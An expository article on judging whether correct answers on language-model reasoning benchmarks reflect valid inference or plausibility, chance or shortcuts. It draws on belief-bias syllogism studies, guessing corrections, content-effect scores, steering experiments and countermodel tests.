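# Correct answers on reasoning benchmarks: how to tell valid inference from plausibility, chance and shortcuts

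## What a correct answer is evidence of

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with reference answers that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The problems may be logic puzzles, school arithmetic, science questions with four options or competition mathematics. The usual score is final-answer accuracy, the share of items on which the model's last answer matches the reference. Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answers. A model can work an answer out from the information in the problem, but it can also pick the option that sounds right, guess, reproduce an answer from its training text, or benefit from an accidental feature of the test.

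Many of the systems that researchers now test are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the technique began in 2022 as a prompting trick. Users got better answers to simple logic and mathematics problems when they showed a model worked examples or asked it to think step by step. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model trained to work this way. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the usual training method, which starts with examples of step-by-step working and then uses reinforcement learning to reward results a checker can verify.

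The extra text does help the model compute the answer. Theoretical work that Millière and Rathkopf cite shows that a transformer, the standard architecture, cannot solve many sequential problems in the single pass that a direct answer allows, and that each further step of writing extends what it can compute. Whether the text also describes how the model produced the answer (its faithfulness) is a separate empirical question. A reward that depends only on the final answer is the same for a careful derivation and a muddled one if both reach the same answer.

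### A true conclusion from a bad argument

An exercise in *Philosophy 112*, an introductory logic course, gives this argument: some ducks are birds; no birds are mammals; therefore no ducks are mammals. All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid. If some ducks were birds and other ducks were mammals, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false. Replacing "ducks" with "pets" makes the fault easier to see. Some pets are birds and no birds are mammals, but the conclusion that no pets are mammals is false, because some pets are dogs.

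An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, the dominant view among logicians is that validity depends only on form, which is what remains when letters replace the words for particular things. "Some A are B, no B are C, so no A are C" is an invalid form, whatever A, B and C stand for. The encyclopedia also gives an example of a valid argument in which every statement is false: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

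A sound argument is valid and has true premises. The toaster argument is unsound because its premises are false, and the duck argument is unsound because it is invalid. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound argument can have one too, so a grader who checks only the conclusion cannot tell whether the argument was sound.

Plausibility is how likely a statement looks given general knowledge, apart from any premises. In experiments with syllogisms (two-premise arguments like the one about ducks), researchers count a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the actual world. "No ducks are mammals" is highly plausible, and a model that answers "true" to it has shown knowledge of zoology rather than logical inference. If the question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises, that knowledge biases the model toward the wrong answer.

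### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning can be defined as reaching an answer by steps that support it and that would carry over to other content. A model might reject the duck argument because the premises leave some ducks unaccounted for, and the same reason applies to the pets. A model that accepts the duck argument because ducks are not mammals has used no step that would carry over.

Researchers disagree about what reasoning requires beyond a correct answer. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) surveyed definitions of reasoning and found that most require logical, systematic thinking, while the literature on language models had come to use the word for a format of output. Højer denies that language models reason in the stricter sense. Formally, a language model is a Markov kernel, a function that maps the text so far to a probability distribution over what comes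 next. Training moves that distribution toward the statistics of the training text, and the training objective does not enforce logical implication. On this view, output that looks like reasoning reflects regularities in the data.

The description is accurate, but it seems to prove too much, because a theorem prover that reads a bounded input and prints one symbol at a time is also a kernel of this kind, and it follows the rules of logic. A network may also learn something that its training objective did not guarantee. Højer's proposed measurement is easier to accept. If t is a rewriting that preserves the logic of a problem, the distributions κ(·|x) and κ(·|t(x)) should differ by no more than some small ε, which then measures how much irrelevant changes disturb the model. Højer adds that even a good result would show only that the kernel is stable.

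The philosopher Ned Block made the classic case for caring about the inner process in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how each processes information. The process need not be a human one. Block imagines Martians whose psychology works quite differently from ours, and calls it crude chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason. Millière and Rathkopf argue similarly about language models. They say a giant lookup table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, since it could not handle a new sum, but a network with a general algorithm for addition could be, even if that algorithm were very unlike human arithmetic.

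Others ask only for reliable behaviour. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. In the same article, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wanted the right answer for the right reason, because that lets people trust a system when nobody can check its results. These positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because reliability on unfamiliar content is the main thing that a general process would produce, and experimenters can test for it without examining the model's internals.

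### Other ways to be right

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will be right about a quarter of the time. A model that favours one option whatever the question can score higher if that option is correct more often than the others. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on simple yes-or-no inferences about what is probable. Most leaned toward "yes" or toward "no" regardless of the item, and only nine scored above a floor set by random answering.

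A model that relies on plausibility answers correctly whenever general knowledge suggests the truth, as with the ducks. A model that relies on recall answers correctly whenever the item, or something very close to it, was in its training text. Recall can also be inexact. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University described to Quanta Magazine a hypothesis of "approximate retrieval", in which reasoning models stitch together pieces of the worked solutions they trained on. This process would be closer to pattern matching than to reasoning, but not identical to either.

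A shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without making the inference the item was written to test. If the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually the right one, choosing by length is a shortcut. So is adding up all the numbers in a word problem because it contains "altogether". Shortcuts can be rational responses to a badly made test, but they fail once the accidental feature they rely on is removed.

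A false positive occurs when a scorer who looks only at final answers gives full credit to a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning. False positives have been common, as shown by a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.5% of o1's were correct throughout, as were 14.3% of o3-mini's and none of DeepSeek R1's. These models are now old, and in the paper's own experiments the gap between right answers and right reasoning was smaller in the best and largest models.

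Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what a system does, from competence, which is what it knows (Firestone 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's linguistics. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues 2025) defines performance on a benchmark as the observed score, and competence as the general ability that the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. A student who cheats on a test, for example, can score well without having the ability it was meant to measure.

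Firestone was mostly concerned with the opposite error, in which a failure hides an ability. Babies drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they drop things because their hands are clumsy and not because they have no idea of gravity. The way a language model is tested can also hide what it can do. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking the model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigned the higher probability. So a wrong answer is imperfect evidence too, and even a system that reasons well will make some mistakes.

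### Ten correct answers in a row

A correct answer is evidence of reasoning only to the extent that reasoning was more likely to produce it than plausibility, chance or shortcuts were. Philosophers call the general principle the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that, by this law, the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under two hypotheses measures how strongly it favors one over the other. The classical school of statistics, associated with R. A. Fisher and with Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law, but anyone willing to assign probabilities to hypotheses can derive it directly from Bayes' theorem.

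Suppose a reasoner answers 95% of items correctly and misses the rest through slips. Someone guessing among four options gets 25% right, and someone who always picks the most plausible option gets 80% right. Now suppose a model answers ten separate items correctly.

| Route to the answers | Right on one item | Right on all ten | Odds for reasoning over this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95% | 60% | – |
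| Plausibility | 80% | 11% | 5.6 to 1 |
| Guessing | 25% | about 1 in a million | 630,000 to 1 |

The last column is (0.95/0.80)¹⁰ for plausibility and (0.95/0.25)¹⁰ for guessing. Ten correct answers in a row rule out guessing but not plausibility. The 5.6 to 1 ratio favouring reasoning over plausibility is weaker evidence than it may look, because it has to be multiplied by the prior odds. A sceptic who started at ten to one against reasoning would still think reasoning less likely than not. One mistake among the ten would reduce the ratio to about 1.2 to 1, and the reasoner has a 40% chance of making at least one.

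A longer test rules out guessing more easily than it rules out plausibility. Four straight correct answers take the odds against guessing past 100 to 1, but reaching the same odds against plausibility takes 27. That 27 assumes the plausible option is right 80% of the time, which is a made-up figure. Blind guessing has an exact probability of success, one in four, but the probability for a model that follows plausibility is unknown until someone measures how often the plausible option is right on that particular test. If it is right 95% of the time, the expected scores for valid inference and plausibility are identical, the ratio for each correct answer is exactly 1, and a thousand more items of the same kind would not help distinguish them.

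The multiplication also requires independent items, which asking the same question again doesn't provide. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that someone guessing afresh each time would get a five-option question right ten times out of ten about once in ten million attempts. But models repeat their errors. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight answers to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options. With its chain of thought switched on, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong option in 77% of pairs of wrong answers to the same question, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Ten identical answers therefore rule out fresh guessing each time but are little evidence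 of why the model settled on that option.

### Correcting a score for guesses

Test designers met the problem of chance long before there were language models. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, explains the traditional remedy. On a test with four options per item, a blind guesser should get one item right for every three wrong, so the scorer subtracts one point for every three wrong answers. With R right answers, W wrong ones and C options, the corrected score is R − W/(C − 1). If nobody skips an item, the same correction in terms of accuracy is

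(p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the observed accuracy and c = 1/C is the chance rate. Althoubi derives it for language models. If a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the items and guesses uniformly on the rest, its accuracy is p = K + (1 − K)c, and solving for K gives the formula.

The correction changes comparisons a good deal. On GPQA-Diamond, Althoubi measured an accuracy of 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with its chain of thought and 38.6% for Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model without reasoning training. With c at 25%, K is about 51% for Qwen and 18% for Gemma. By the same arithmetic, a fifth of Qwen's correct answers and more than half of Gemma's were lucky guesses. Designers of current benchmarks use the correction to put different question formats on one scale. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machinery, notes that a score of 0.5 is no better than chance when the chance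 level is one half, but is above chance when the level is one quarter.

The correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. Frederic Lord called this "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974). People often know enough to rule out an option or two. In an example from Frary, a student knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can eliminate one option on each. By guessing among the other three, the student would get five right on average and keep 1⅔ points after the correction. The formula also doesn't remove an individual's good luck, because it subtracts only what an average guesser would have gained.

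The chance level c is also a choice. If 70% of the answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes", a program that always prints "yes" scores 70%, and the formula with c set to one half converts that score to 40% knowledge. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) avoids this by setting c to the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is 70% here, so the program's corrected score is zero.

Plausibility can't be corrected for in this way, because there is no standard rate to subtract. With four options, the formula lowers the plausibility-follower's score only from 80% to 73%, even though the follower ignores every premise. The test needs different items. Suppose it contains only questions on which the plausible answer is wrong, and the follower's accuracy drops to 20% while the reasoner's stays at 95%. Three correct answers in a row then favour reasoning by 107 to 1, which is stronger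 evidence than 27 in a row on ordinary questions. Psychologists had been writing such items for decades to study belief bias in people, who also tend to accept a bad argument when they find its conclusion believable.

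## Syllogisms that set validity against believability

Psychologists who study belief bias write four kinds of item by combining valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Most modern experiments follow the design in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). The table shows the paper's items about cigarettes, slightly reworded. The percentages show how often people accepted each kind of argument, across all the paper's topics, in three experiments.

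| Kind of item | Example | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
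| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Both valid arguments have the form "No A are B; some C are B; so some C are not A". The Cs that are B cannot be A, so the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The invalid arguments swap the terms of the conclusion, giving "some A are not C". In the believable case, suppose every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette, and some other cigarettes are cheap and not addictive. Both premises would be true, but the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes would be false.

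The two believable arguments have the same conclusion, and so do the two unbelievable ones. A person who judged only the conclusion would accept both believable arguments and reject both unbelievable ones. That person would be right whenever validity and belief agree, wrong whenever they conflict, and would score 50% overall. (A worked solution with a correct answer and a broken step sets a similar trap for a model that has to grade it.)

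Evans and colleagues ran three experiments at Plymouth Polytechnic, with 24, 64 and 32 students. Most of the students read the premises in a short passage resembling a news article and said whether the conclusion followed if the passage was true. In the first experiment, they answered correctly 92% of the time when the conclusion's validity matched its believability and 27% of the time when the two conflicted. Accuracy on the conflicting items was 48% and 43% in the later experiments. In all three, the students still accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones.

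That last result could have come from a shortcut, because students could have told valid items from invalid ones by matching words. In the valid items of the first two experiments, "some" went with the same term in the premise and the conclusion, as in "some cigarettes are cheap" and "some cigarettes are not addictive", but it never did in the invalid items. For the third experiment, Evans and colleagues removed this cue by adding items with a different arrangement of terms, and the results barely changed.

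Forty-eight of the students thought aloud as they worked. When they mentioned only the conclusion of an invalid but believable argument, they answered in line with belief 73% of the time, compared with 54% when they went from the premises to the conclusion. Attention to the premises reduced the bias but did not remove it. Evans and colleagues thought the comments partly reflected how the students had reached their answers and were partly rationalisations of answers reached in another way.

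The design has one flaw that rewording can't fix. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise. In the cigarette example, "no addictive things are cheap" is false. People judging a valid but unbelievable argument therefore face an odd premise as well as an odd conclusion, and either could lead them to reject it.

### A lower threshold for saying "valid"

In the first experiment, the students accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. Psychologists long took this pattern to mean that belief affects how well people reason. On one account, people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree.

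Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged that interpretation in 2010 with signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, explain the critique and test it on a larger body of data. The theory assumes that each argument strikes a person as more or less strong. Valid arguments tend to seem stronger than invalid ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The person says "valid" whenever the strength passes some threshold. Reasoning ability is the distance between the curves, and the threshold is a separate matter of how willing the person is to say "valid". If the curves have the same width, the distance is

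d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of valid arguments that the person accepts, F is the share of invalid arguments that the person accepts, and Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve.

Suppose someone's d′ is 1. With a neutral threshold, they accept 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a difference of 38 points. With a more lenient threshold, they accept 95% and 74%, a difference of 21 points. Only the threshold has changed, so the drop from 38 to 21 points does not mean that they are reasoning worse.

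Dube and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each judgement, which gives acceptance rates at several thresholds. The rates for believable and unbelievable arguments fell along one curve, as expected if people separate valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases but say "valid" more readily when they believe the conclusion. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 such studies with 993 participants and found no overall difference in d′ between believable and unbelievable conclusions.

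People differed in ways the overall result did not show. In one of the studies, Trippas and colleagues also had 182 participants' scores on a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. Those who got at least one of its three questions right had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, while those who got none right had 0.49 and 0.55. So belief does seem to affect the reasoning of people who tend to check their answers. They are better at judging whether a conclusion follows when they disbelieve it.

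The effect also remains when the formula is applied to Evans and colleagues' figures. Their second experiment gives a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. But those figures pool 64 people who each saw one item of each kind, and pooling different people and items can distort d′, so Trippas and colleagues modelled people and items separately.

A believable conclusion might lower a person's threshold for accepting an argument, or it might make every argument for it seem stronger, valid or not. Both possibilities predict the same answers in this design. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used a more elaborate signal detection model to argue that the threshold changes. The difference matters less for deciding whether a correct answer shows valid inference than it does to psychologists, because either way believability has changed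 an answer that should depend only on the argument's form. This can happen even in someone who can partly tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Fourteen models and 160 syllogisms

Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave these tests to language models in work first circulated in 2022 and published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) recount in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* that the models showed content effects both on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, in which people choose the cards they must turn over to check a rule. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

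Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 more recent models. They began with 40 syllogisms in ordinary words and made three variants of each. One replaced the terms with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", one swapped the order of the premises, and one did both. None of these changes affects validity. The nonsense-word variant controls for plausibility because a conclusion about invented things is neither believable nor unbelievable.

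The models' average accuracy on validity ranged from 52% for Llama 3.2 1B, close to chance, to 99.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six of the 14 scored above 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions of an item 99% of the time. Such agreement is good evidence only when accuracy is also high. Llama 3.2 3B gave matching answers 92% of the time, mostly by calling everything invalid, and its accuracy was 59%.

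Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias as accuracy on items where validity and believability agree minus accuracy on items where they conflict. The gap averaged 10.8 points. It was under 2 points for four of the best models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

The average is misleading, however, because Poddar and colleagues counted every nonsense conclusion as unbelievable. Half of their 160 items have nonsense conclusions. Their totals imply the following numbers of items of each kind:

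| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Of the 82 items where validity and belief supposedly agree, 18 are valid and believable and 64 are invalid and unbelievable. Most of the 78 conflicting items are valid. A program that answered "invalid" every time, without reading the items, would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, and so would appear to have a belief bias of 52 percentage points.

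More generally, a model that ignored believability altogether would have an expected gap of

0.524 × (accuracy on invalid items − accuracy on valid items).

Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments and rejected about 98% of the invalid ones. Its tendency to answer "invalid" would by itself produce a gap of 43 points, almost all of the 46.9 that Poddar and colleagues attributed to belief. Gemma 3 27B tended to answer "valid" and had a gap of −13.7 points. The same calculation for all 14 models gives an average expected gap of about 7 points. Believability may explain the remaining 4 points or so of the reported average, but most of it could have come from a general preference for one answer. The small gaps of the best models are safer to interpret, because a model that is right 99% of the time has little room for bias of any kind.

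Nonsense items are more useful as a category of their own. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept them separate when testing reasoning about what people must or may do. On syllogisms of this kind, GPT-4o scored 83% when the content agreed with common sense, 79% when it contradicted common sense and 73% when it was nonsense. Invented words removed the conflict with belief but didn't make the problem easier, perhaps because they are harder to keep track of. A model's score on nonsense items is therefore an imperfect measure of how it would reason without beliefs about the subject.

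### The content-effect score

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a score that avoids the problem with the simple gap. Let A be accuracy, with V or I for valid or invalid and P or U for plausible or implausible conclusions. The content effect is

CE = ½[(A(V,P) − A(V,U)) + (A(I,U) − A(I,P))].

The first difference measures how much a plausible conclusion helps when the right answer is "valid", and the second measures how much an implausible conclusion helps when the right answer is "invalid". A model that judges every argument only by whether its conclusion is plausible scores 1, and a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on plausibility scores 0. A model that always gives the same answer also scores 0, whatever the mix of valid and invalid items, because each difference compares items with the same right answer.

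Their dataset has 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 combinations of premises, with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They kept 30% of the items for testing. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, when it had to answer at once and when it wrote a chain of thought first.

| Kind of item | Immediate answer | With chain of thought |
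|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |

For immediate answers, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 points, and their average gives a content effect of 0.348. With a chain of thought, the differences fall to 5.6 and 13.4 points, and the content effect falls to about 0.095 (0.096 in the paper's main table). The same formula gives 0.65, 0.39 and 0.50 for the students in Evans and colleagues' three experiments. The comparison is rough because the items were different, but the model's answers were somewhat less biased than the students' when immediate and much less biased with a chain of thought.

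The pattern held for most of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. Content effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for immediate answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with a chain of thought. Qwen3-32B was an exception. Its content effect was already small and stayed at 0.06, although its accuracy rose from 91% to 96%.

Poddar and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant benefit from asking for step-by-step thinking, probably because their prompt also told the models to respond with exactly one word, so the models could not write out the steps. Bertolazzi and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer.

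When Qwen3-14B had to answer at once, it accepted 97% of valid and 9% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, a signal detection d′ of about 3.3. With implausible conclusions it accepted 61% and 3%, a d′ of about 2.2. So an implausible conclusion seems to have made the model worse at separating valid from invalid arguments, as well as less likely to accept arguments as valid. Evans and colleagues' students, by contrast, separated them better when they disbelieved the conclusion. The model's d′ estimates depend on a handful of errors in some cells, so the comparison is worth repeating with more items.

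### Validity and truth inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues examined models' internal activity to find out why a model would confuse validity with truth. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which represent the text as long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model represents a property in a simple way, points for texts with the property should lie in a consistent direction from points for texts without it.

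They looked for such directions by taking a difference in means. They gave a model many syllogisms and recorded its activity at a given layer just before it answered. They then subtracted the average activity for arguments it went on to call invalid from the average for those it went on to call valid, which gave a validity direction for that layer. They found a plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether simple statements such as "all evergreens are pines" were true or false. They sorted the items by the model's answers rather than the correct ones, so the directions describe the model's own judgements.

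A direction found this way might play no part in producing the model's answers. To check, Bertolazzi and colleagues used steering, which alters a model's activity as it runs. They added the validity direction when the model would otherwise have answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model would have answered "valid". Steering in the early layers changed almost none of the answers, but steering in some late layers reversed nearly all of them. Steering with the plausibility direction affected judgements of truth just as strongly.

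They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. In the layers where steering worked well, the similarity between validity and plausibility was 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B (the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.48). As controls, they found directions for two other either-or questions: whether one word names a broader category than another, and whether a request is harmful. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap between validity and plausibility doesn't arise merely because both tasks have two possible answers.

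The most direct evidence came from swapping the directions. Adding the plausibility direction while a model judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction while it judged a statement could change "false" to "true". In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three quarters of the answers in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the highest rate was about half.

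These experiments show that activity associated with truth can change the model's judgement of validity, but it is less clear what the shared direction represents. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval, and the effective layers are close to the point where the model chooses its answer, so part of the overlap might be a general tendency to approve or disapprove. The controls don't exclude this, because "harmless" and "broader category" are not approving answers in the same sense. A third judgement with an approving answer, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, would have been a stronger control.

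There is some evidence that the overlap matters for ordinary behaviour. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity of the directions went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. But a chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so the overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Writing out the steps may give a model enough evidence about validity that plausibility makes little difference to its answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured activity only at the point just before the answer, so they could not follow how the judgement developed through the text.

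Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted a model's average activity over all the true-or-false questions from its average over all the validity questions, then added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged syllogisms. This debiasing vector was meant to push the model toward treating the question as one about validity. For immediate answers, it reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. They chose the layer for the vector based on which gave good results, so these figures may slightly overstate the benefit.

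Qwen2.5-32B's overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, but its mistakes no longer depended much on whether the conclusion was plausible. With a chain of thought, it reached 94.6%, so removing the influence of plausibility is evidently not enough to make a model reason well.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that the confusion comes from the training text. People who write down a valid argument usually believe its premises, so most valid arguments in the text also have true conclusions, and a model would have few chances to learn to distinguish validity from truth. The idea is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the training text. The experiments on models' internals also used models with only 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest models may represent validity differently.

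### What a content effect of zero leaves open

A model that always answers "valid" has a content effect of zero, and so does one that answers at random. Both can be detected from their accuracy, but other shortcuts can do better than chance. People, for instance, tend to accept a conclusion that uses the same kind of words as the premises, such as "some" or "not", which psychologists call the atmosphere effect. A model that relied on this shortcut would ignore plausibility and still get many syllogisms right. Evans and colleagues controlled for the effect by using only conclusions that it favoured equally, but Bertolazzi and colleagues' score does not control for it.

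Gemma-3-12B is a milder example of bias that the score doesn't detect. With a chain of thought, its content effect was almost zero, at −0.006. But it was right on 99% or more of valid arguments and only 90% of invalid ones, whether or not the conclusions were plausible. It answered "valid" too often, and this bias cancels out in the score because it was about the same for plausible and implausible conclusions.

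Task 11 of SemEval 2026, part of an annual series of contests in language processing, addressed this by measuring both kinds of bias. Teams built systems to judge syllogisms by form alone. In one training item, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The organisers averaged two measures, one for the effect of plausibility and one for the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid items. They ranked systems by the ratio of accuracy to this average, so a system needed both high accuracy and low bias to rank well.

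The system in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) scored a perfect 100 on the basic English task without any step that resembles working out an argument. It used pattern-matching rules and a language model to reduce each syllogism to its form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 that are valid in classical logic. There are only 256 possible forms when the order of the terms in the conclusion is fixed, so the table can list every valid one.

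Whether using this table counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is meant to measure. The table ignores content, which is correct when judging validity, and it will never fail on a new syllogism that the system has parsed correctly. In that respect it is better than Millière and Rathkopf's table of memorised sums. But it can't assess an argument with three premises, or one about who chased whom. A language model might have memorised the valid forms from logic textbooks, and a perfect score on syllogisms would not show whether it had. The score would be good evidence that the model separates form from content, but weak evidence that it can reason about forms it has not seen.

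Some correct answers also depend on convention. The argument "all labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines" is valid if we assume that at least one labrador exists. In modern logic, "all labradors are dogs" is true even if there are no labradors, so both premises could be true in a world without dogs, where the conclusion would be false. Nine of the 24 classical forms depend on the assumption that the terms are not empty. Bertolazzi and colleagues made this assumption when they labelled their items, but their prompts did not mention it, so a model that applied the modern convention would lose marks for a defensible answer. This should lower its accuracy more than it distorts its content effect, because the same forms appear with plausible and implausible conclusions. The main form in Evans and colleagues' experiments avoids the problem because one of its premises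 already implies that some of the things in question exist.

### Asking for a countermodel

A stricter test is to construct a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. Finding one proves that the argument is invalid, and a judgement of plausibility cannot produce one. The pets that showed the argument about ducks was invalid were an informal countermodel. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested whether language models could construct exact ones, and compared the results with how well the models could tell which conclusions follow.

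The simplest example is the argument that every F is a G, a is a G, and therefore a is an F. To show that it is invalid, the model must give a countermodel in a world of two objects, 0 and 1, by saying which are F, which are G and which one is a. In one correct answer, only 0 is F, both objects are G, and a is 1. Every F is then a G, and a is a G, but a is not an F. The automated solver Z3 checks each answer, so any correct countermodel is accepted.

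For the validity task, Rabern and colleagues gave the models a set of premises and six possible conclusions, and asked which of the six conclusions had to follow from the premises. The results split the models into two groups.

| Model | Validity | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.2% | 13.3% |
| o3 | 98.8% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were good at identifying conclusions that follow but very poor at constructing countermodels to show why others don't. Of the study's two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 was almost perfect at both tasks, and Qwen3-32B also did well on both. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong countermodels were correctly formatted but didn't work, usually because they made one of the premises false.

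GPT-4o may still have reasoned its way to its correct answers about validity. Someone can see that a conclusion follows by deriving it from the premises, without refuting the alternatives, and a person who is good at derivations may be bad at inventing worlds. The errors on the validity task partly fit this explanation, since in 58% of them the model picked the right conclusion but also included others that did not follow. The low scores do show that a high score for judging validity is poor evidence of a more general grasp of it.

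Rabern and colleagues found similar evidence in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Training it on 100,000 countermodel problems raised its success rate on new ones from zero to 23% but did not improve its judgements of validity. Training it on both countermodels and translation into logical notation lowered its validity score, mostly because it gave fewer clear answers. The clear answers it did give were right about as often as before.

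Plausibility played little part in these results. Rabern and colleagues wrote each validity problem in plain English and in nonsense words borrowed from Lewis Carroll, and average accuracy was 83.0% in the English version and 84.4% in the nonsense version. This doesn't contradict the belief bias in the syllogism studies, because the English sentences didn't set logic against strong beliefs. They described such things as a human who chased a donkey that chased it back, which general knowledge gives little reason to believe or doubt.

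A guessed countermodel can be correct. In the example with F and G, 6 of the 32 possible answers are correct, so a blind guess would succeed 19% of the time. The real items have three to five premises and often involve relations between objects, so guesses should succeed far less often. A score of 10% might still include some lucky guesses, but guessing could not plausibly produce o3's 98.7% on 300 problems.

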